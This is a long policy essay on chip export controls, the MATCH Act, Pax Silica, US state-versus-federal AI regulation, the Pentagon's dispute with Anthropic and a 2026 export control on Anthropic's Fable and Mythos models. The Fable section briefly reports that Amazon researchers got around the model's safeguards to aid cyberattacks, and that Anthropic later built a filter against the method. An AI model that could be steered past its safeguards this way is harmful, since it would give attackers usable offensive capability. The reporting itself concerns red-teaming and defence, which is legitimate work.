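In 2019, ASML was about to send its first EUV scanner to China when the Dutch government blocked the sale under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article, adds that the scanner had too little American content for Washington to forbid the sale directly. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China ever since.

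Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead. A factory can print finer lines with these machines by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend 950 this way. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC would need about twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and each wafer takes more time in the machine. Having more machines can partly make up for having worse ones, which is why the argument moved on to DUV.

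In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on wider export controls but did not publish its terms. That July Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands did the same for the most advanced DUV immersion machines. No treaty binds the three countries. Each government decides on its own licences and enforces them against its own companies. In September 2024 the Dutch also took over the licensing of two older immersion models, which the United States had controlled directly until then.

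These controls are still in force, but they left Chinese companies plenty of time to buy equipment. AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025) reports a House China committee finding that ASML sold 70% of its immersion systems to China in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. The five largest toolmakers, three of them American, sold $38 billion of equipment to China that year, 39% of their revenue. The committee wanted wider controls, and many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Still, Hindustan Times reports an estimate that Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

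The controls also let ASML, Tokyo Electron and other Dutch and Japanese toolmakers service machines they have already sold to advanced Chinese factories, while their American competitors are barred from servicing those factories, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. This includes machines the Dutch and Japanese companies could no longer sell to China today. Their engineers can keep a scanner useful for years after a sales ban by providing the spare parts, calibration and software updates it needs.

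### Defence pacts and the Gulf agreements

Governments cooperate on military AI mostly through pacts they made for other purposes. AUKUS, a 2021 agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for nuclear-powered submarines but also has a programme on AI and autonomous systems. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries used a joint group of drones to find military targets, and exchanged and retrained the AI models in flight. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that adds Canada and New Zealand, issued joint guidance in 2024 on protecting AI systems from attack. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and bought an AI system from Palantir for its military command in 2025.

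The AI work in these pacts is about sharing technology and good practice. The guidance and principles are voluntary, and none of the work commits a member to withhold chips or machines from China. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, from the Hoover Institution, proposes three overlapping circles of cooperation: one for countries that defend themselves together, one for countries that produce AI, and one for everyone worried about its risks. This would let Washington keep its most sensitive work among close allies and still discuss safety with a much larger group.

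The Gulf agreements of 2025 required more of the countries that signed them. During Trump's visit that May, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Press reports of the preliminary terms said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule's standard cap had allowed over three years. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres on a similar scale and to align its security rules with Washington's. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, agreed to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

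The United States can enforce these promises because every shipment still needs a licence. The Commerce Department did not approve the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain until November 2025, six months after the visit. This fits the strategy of leverage, although the conditions were mainly about investment and security rather than the safety commitments that Heim and O'Keefe had also wanted.

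War has since shown another risk of putting so much compute in the Gulf. Fighting with Iran stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026 (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said the crisis made work with the UAE "even more meaningful". A supporter of the strategy of control could equally conclude that the chips should be kept somewhere safer.

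### The AI exports programme

Trump ordered the American AI exports programme on 23 July 2025, the day he published his AI Action Plan. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign markets, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government uses diplomacy and loans to support the packages it selects. The Commerce Department began setting up the programme that October by asking companies how it should work.

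The programme follows the strategy of diffusion. Buyers sign commercial contracts and are not required to exclude China, but a ministry that runs its services on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch to Huawei. Companies in the programme must still obey export controls, so the Commerce Department could refuse to license a sale it had helped promote.

### Pax Silica

Helberg's own project is Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. According to the Hudson Institute, he had earlier served on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, counts seven signatories at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Other counts run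 as high as eleven, probably because they include governments that attended the launch or joined soon after.

Membership grew to 25 by August 2026. The newer members include India, Qatar, the UAE, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. Taiwan attended the launch only as a guest, according to NE Global, and it isn't on The National's list of members from June 2026. The grouping therefore seems to have formed without Taiwan, which makes most of the chips.

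The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. It uses verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor" for their joint work on securing supply chains, and says they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. It sets no export controls, penalties or deadlines. It does not mention China, although its complaints about dumping and overcapacity are ones Western governments usually make about China. A country can sign it and still sell chipmaking machines to Chinese factories, as the Netherlands does.

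In June 2026 Helberg's office added a statement on AI opportunity, which 35 countries signed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg told the signatories that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Many people in the governance-focused coalition would welcome the original declaration's aim of securing the chip supply chain but object to a promise to regulate lightly.

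On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Neither the EU nor any of its members, including the Netherlands, signed. The ten countries agreed to work together to protect technologies that would give a hostile country a meaningful military advantage, as well as infrastructure such as ports, networks and energy systems. They also proposed five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on AI security, but this declaration has no means of enforcement either.

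### How the MATCH Act would work

Senators and representatives of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make allies' rules as strict as America's. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out this sequence:

1. The Commerce and State departments list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
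2. They negotiate with each ally that makes such equipment, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to get controls with the same practical effect.
3. By a fixed deadline they certify to Congress whether each ally has adopted these controls. They can extend the deadline once if the ally is taking concrete steps.
4. If talks have failed, the Commerce Department imposes American controls on the ally's equipment.
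5. It can lift them if the ally later adopts its own, and must restore them if the ally weakens those.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) has the same structure but different terms.

| | Senate bill | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to list equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
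| When American controls apply | The ally hasn't matched them, and officials certify that diplomacy is exhausted and delay would materially harm US security | The ally hasn't matched them |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

The House text gives allies more time than the Senate bill but leaves American officials less discretion. Under the Senate bill, an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could decline to certify that further delay would do serious harm. News reports in December said allies would have eight months, but this doesn't show which version prevailed, because the Senate's 150 days plus its full extension also total 240 days.

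Both versions would extend American law to foreign equipment with any American content, even a single part. In 2019, the US government could not block the EUV sale on its own because its rules applied only above a minimum threshold of American content. The bill would also cover foreign machines containing chips presumably made with American technology, and nearly every modern machine contains such chips.

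The Senate bill would bar sales of all DUV immersion machines to China, including the older models that Chinese factories can still buy. It would also cut off advanced factories and five named groups: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Foreign companies that already run factories in China, such as South Korean memory makers, would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

The Senate bill would have required a licence to repair, update or adjust machines in the covered factories, and set a policy of refusing it. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in early December that negotiators had softened this, so companies would need American permission to service the machines but would not face an outright ban. She also reported that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for the final NDAA, though they had not yet published the text or voted on it.

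This change may matter more than the ban on new machines. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance their output of working chips could start to fall within 12 to 18 months. If that is right, a servicing ban would have had the fastest effect of any measure in the bill. The new version would let the Commerce Department, and in practice the president, decide how much maintenance China gets.

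### What the allies object to

ASML has the most to lose. Figures for its exposure to China vary, partly because some cover all its revenue and others only its machine sales.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| China's share of machine sales, 2022 | about 15% |
| China's share of machine sales, 2024 | about 40% |
| China's share of all revenue, 2025 | 29.1% |
| China's expected share of all revenue, 2026 | about 20% |
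| Fall in revenue under a full servicing ban | 14% to 15% |
| Fall in operating income under a full servicing ban | 16% to 17% |

ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, of which China accounted for about €9.5 billion. The last two estimates come from Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, who has an incentive to stress the damage, and they assume an outright ban that negotiators have since dropped. China's share of revenue was already falling by about a third in 2026 without the new law.

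Dutch ministers object mainly to the American claim of authority over a Dutch company. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called unilateral measures that apply outside American territory unacceptable. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the approach coercion, and the EU's trade commissioner said allies should agree on controls rather than impose them, according to UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on European chip exports*. The Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the US bill (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

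European critics also point out that Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds while asking ASML to give up the Chinese market. This is a fair complaint about the administration, but less so about the bill's sponsors, several of whom opposed the chip sales too. ASML could face penalties from both sides. China's 2026 decrees threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, and China could also limit exports of raw materials.

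The objection most relevant to American security is that the law would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines, according to Dassen. The lost sales would also shrink the research budgets that keep Western toolmakers ahead. Chinese suppliers' share of China's tool market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate in Hindustan Times. If ASML's engineers left, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take its machines apart to copy them.

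Moolenaar, of the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would build its own industry anyway, using ASML's machines, and eventually push ASML out of the market. FDD Action (2026), a security advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. A Bernstein analyst told Hindustan Times that Chinese factories cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. That is evidence that the EUV ban has worked, but a wider DUV ban may still be needed, because more DUV machines would let China make more of the chips it already makes.

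A wider ban would also affect people who have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Other countries would probably pay more for those chips and for older types of memory.

The newsletter Amuse on X takes Trump's side and argues that the law would weaken his bargaining position, because allies would know in advance what they had to give up and when. It cites the Dutch licensing change of 2024 as proof that flexible diplomacy works. But the Dutch took over those licences after the United States had begun controlling the machines, so the episode also suggests that the threat of American controls can lead an ally to change its policy.

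### Agreements that include the rival

The chip controls need only the few countries that make essential equipment, but every one of them has to take part. If Japan and the United States stopped selling etching machines to China but another capable supplier didn't, China would buy from that supplier. By contrast, an agreement on AI safety, such as a promise by twenty countries to test their models for dangerous abilities, would achieve little without China, which has some of the strongest developers.

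The hosts of the international AI safety summits invited China. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to work together to understand the risks but did not commit to stopping or inspecting any project. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused.

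A government can take part in both kinds of arrangement. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the next meeting in the series, and joined Pax Silica at a ceremony there, as The Siasat Daily's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports. But the two aims can conflict. The governance-focused coalition would need China's cooperation to check how Chinese data centres are being used, and Beijing is less likely to cooperate with governments that are also trying to limit its chip supply. Hawks would reply that China has more reason to negotiate when it is short of chips. Neither side can cite an inspection agreement that would test these claims.

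### China's offer

China presents itself as the partner of countries that the American system leaves out. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 his government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended (Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*).

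The organisation will be based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). These aims are as general as those of the Pax Silica Declaration. Published accounts of the agreement mention no power to inspect laboratories or punish members. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and gives totals of ten African and twelve Asian states.

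Xi made a more practical offer the next day, promising developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. He also proposed joint work with South-East Asian, Arab and African regional organisations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He called for people to keep control of AI, which the governance-focused coalition would support. He criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above others', an obvious reference to the chip controls. China has less to offer in hardware, since Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

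States that both the United States and China want as partners have responded differently. Singapore and the Philippines joined Pax Silica, while Indonesia and Laos helped found China's organisation. Argentina sided with the United States and Brazil with China. India, which the Diffusion Rule had put in its middle tier, joined Pax Silica while trying to finish a trade deal with the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some people saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, which would be a good reason to join.

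Kazakhstan joined both declarations, which it could do because neither makes a member give anything up. The UAE had to give up some ties to China when it wanted large numbers of American chips. The Emirati AI company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, a year before Trump's visit.

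## Regulation at home and government power over AI models, 2025 to 2026

Competition with China has also affected what American politicians will require of American companies. In 2025 the Trump administration and several AI companies argued that safety rules would make the country lose its lead, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from making their own. In June 2026 an export control order from the same administration led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users worldwide.

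### The race as an argument against rules

In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership. The next month Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these and many similar statements.

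Companies made the same argument that March, in their comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. OpenAI wrote that state laws could harm American competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. The companies plainly had an interest in what they proposed, particularly OpenAI, whose proposal would have replaced state requirements with cooperation that a company could refuse.

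Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could do by removing risks, so a government should win first and regulate later. If both sides reason this way, each gives the other a reason to drop its safeguards. The title of his paper, "Mutually Assured Deregulation", refers to this outcome.

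He finds a milder version of the same reasoning in China. Beijing's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a general licensing requirement that had been in the draft, but they still require companies to register algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". China, which Cruz wanted to outrace by avoiding regulation, therefore has national rules for AI services, though many of them exist to control what people can read.

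### Testing the three premises

According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A burst of speed now produces a lead that rivals can't quickly close.
2. Rules slow developers enough to affect the race.
3. Getting to the frontier first adds more to a country's security than rapid, lightly supervised releases take away.

He argues that all three are false. He disputes the first with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. At the time, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment.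 Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

These figures probably exaggerate how fast the lead disappeared, because a test can't show much of a gap between two models that both score near the maximum. Still, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that Chinese developers were following closely, even if they used American chips and perhaps copied an American model. The premise looks weak for the models of the past few years, but it could still be true of superintelligence if automated research made a small lead grow.

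On the second premise, Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about liability discourages investment. He relies partly on research into environmental law, including a 2017 review that found regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is some evidence that businesses overstate the cost of regulation. But a carmaker that spends three extra months on emissions tests doesn't usually lose its market to a foreign rival, while people who believe in an AI race think a similar delay might have that result for an AI laboratory.

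Whether the third premise holds depends on the danger. Abiri expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation first, then models that help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. A country that races without safeguards could create each of these dangers for itself. Events in 2026 partly supported his view. Anthropic's Mythos models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the administration asked to examine such models before their release.

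American rules would not bind Chinese developers, however. If a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model six months later, criminals could use that one. American oversight would then mainly give banks and power companies time to repair their software. Even a few months would help, because criminals could not use later models to exploit flaws that had already been repaired.

Abiri makes a good general case against dropping oversight, but he is less helpful to a legislator deciding whether a particular rule is worth the time it takes.

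### What rules cost in a close race

The evidence that the American lead is short also supports the people Abiri argues against. If the best Chinese model is four months behind, an American laboratory that loses two months to regulation loses half its lead.

The delay a rule causes depends on which part of the work it affects. If the government took 30 days to test each new model before release, the laboratory could start on the next model while it waited, so every release would come out a month late, but the delay wouldn't grow. A rule that made research itself 10% slower would set progress back about 1.2 months every year and eliminate a four-month lead in a little over three years. The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese laboratories learn from American models, because their progress would slow too.

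The state bills aimed at frontier developers mostly impose, at most, the first kind of cost. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lawyers and safety staff would do this work, which would take few engineers away from building the next model.

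Companies complain more about the number of different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions about adoption.

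The emphasis on adoption may give the industry a better argument than the race to the frontier does. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power by using a technology widely, conflicting rules for hospitals and small businesses could do more harm than a month's delay at OpenAI. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gives the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may keep to do so. A single national standard would fix this problem, but it wouldn't have to be weak.

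### Where the hawks disagree

Some hawks want strict export controls and few rules at home. Feith told the Senate that these positions are consistent, because the United States has never thought that free enterprise required it to sell its most sensitive technology to hostile powers. He said it would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. On this view, export controls leave American companies free to grow at home and in friendly countries.

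People who hold this position judge both questions by the effect on China alone. But Feith also called Mythos a warning of how powerful AI could become in hacking, and expected similar moments in biology. Keeping such a model out of China would not stop an American criminal from using it, so a hawk who takes the warning seriously has a reason to want some checks at home as well.

Other hawks do want regulation at home. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories to prevent Chinese theft, and the obstructors Hausenloy describes would build up the government's ability to test models. In *The Flood*, Leicht names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as examples of hawkish officials whom opponents of AI rules might try to portray as safety campaigners. These officials' concerns overlap with those of the governance-focused coalition.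 Safety researchers and officials who defend government networks both want to know what a new model can do before attackers get it. But those officials have little professional reason to test whether a chatbot harms children or a hiring program discriminates.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Preemption had more support among Republicans than that vote suggests. By November Republican lawmakers were promoting it again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

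Trump then tried to act without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

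Some states retreated before any court had ruled. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, White House officials wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary that June and plans to bring the bill back.

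The opposition to preemption includes groups that agree on little else. Leicht describes an alliance that ranges from committed Democrats to the populist right and includes child-safety groups and labour unions. Family groups want states to have the power to regulate chatbots that children use. Populists distrust the large technology companies, and state legislators don't want to lose their authority to the federal government.

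It is less clear whether security hawks belong to this alliance. Nearly every hawk in the Senate voted to remove the moratorium, but so did nearly everyone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, published the hawks' 2025 letter against H20 sales and has also campaigned against preemption. Its allies on chips don't necessarily share its position on state laws. Feith, for example, signed the letter but favours light regulation. The hawks' support for state laws seems much weaker than their support for chip controls.

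### Why safety groups refused a bargain

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have strengthened and funded the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models.

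Leading safety groups rejected the bargain. One told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings. According to Leicht, the advertisements didn't discuss the draft's effect on safety. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

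Leicht, who liked the draft, gives two reasons why the safety groups refused. They expected better offers as the public grew more concerned about AI. They had also defeated the 2025 moratorium together with child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never trade away state laws for rules about frontier models. A safety group that accepted the trade would have lost those allies. Leicht worries that legislators willing to compromise will now expect to be punished for it.

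The offers did improve. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The election may have done more than the advertisements to produce this offer. Her proposal does not specify who would decide whether a law is more protective. Congress had still passed nothing by early December, so the safety groups' strategy had also left developers without federal audits.

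Fiefia has suggested another division, in which states would keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This might suit hawks too, since the federal share includes most of what concerns them. But it would give up state bills on catastrophic risk, including much of Fiefia's own, before Congress had shown it could agree on a replacement.

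### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration wanted few rules for AI companies, but it also objected when a company restricted how the government could use its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. That September, according to Anthropic's court petition, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that current AI systems weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

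On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials had traditionally used this label for suppliers connected to foreign adversaries. Hegseth sent formal notices on 4 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

| Law | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252, on defence supply chains | Federal district court in northern California | Unlawful, 27 August |
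| 41 U.S.C. 4713, on federal purchasing | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied the company a chance to respond, and that its risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of Anthropic's technology (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling did not require the department to keep using Claude.

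The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the purchasing law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would add to the restrictions it already builds into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says the department could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

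On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to it.

The department had a reasonable point about who should decide how the armed forces operate. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument for a government AGI project. But the department could have changed suppliers without punishing the old one. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's reading could reach every government contractor. If so, the ruling would affect other AI developers, because any safeguard that makes a model refuse some requests might count as a security risk.

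### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign in May, gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

The National Security Agency and other agencies had until 1 August to devise secret tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. A model that did well enough would become a "covered frontier model", a term the order itself does not define. The government could also help choose which partners get a covered model first, which gives it some influence over the model's commercial release.

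The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the order requires no licence or advance approval. The order rests on the president's authority over federal agencies and on money Congress has already provided, so companies can decline to take part. It has no expiry date, but any president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's. The Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, and it sees a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards security against attack.

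The order's secrecy is a problem even for companies that cooperate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that officials need to share results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying. If the government classed a company's model as covered, the company would have little information with which to dispute the decision.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone.

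Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, by then no longer the White House AI adviser, said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had got Fable to identify minor flaws in software, and that weaker models could find the same ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the ban kept very little from foreign attackers, but both accounts come from parties to the dispute.

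The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that this was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

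The department cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although it was banning foreigners from everywhere. It also had to show that using a model counts as exporting it. A person who types a question to Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty:

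- Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but the department has said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.
- It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- Its rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States leaves out software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the original code.

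The government's best argument is that a rival could train a copy of Fable on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. But for most users this is only a possibility, and the rules generally require an actual release.

Chinese companies benefit from the same gap in the law when they rent American chips abroad. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests most members thought existing law didn't cover it. The administration had also given up a firmer basis for controlling models when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

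The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had reassessed the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also said they had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

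Anthropic had by then trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for testing. The administration therefore got from one company much of what the June order had made voluntary. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

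### Security powers compared with public regulation

Leicht calls the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat". It differs from ordinary regulation in who can see the rules, how a company can challenge them and which harms they cover.

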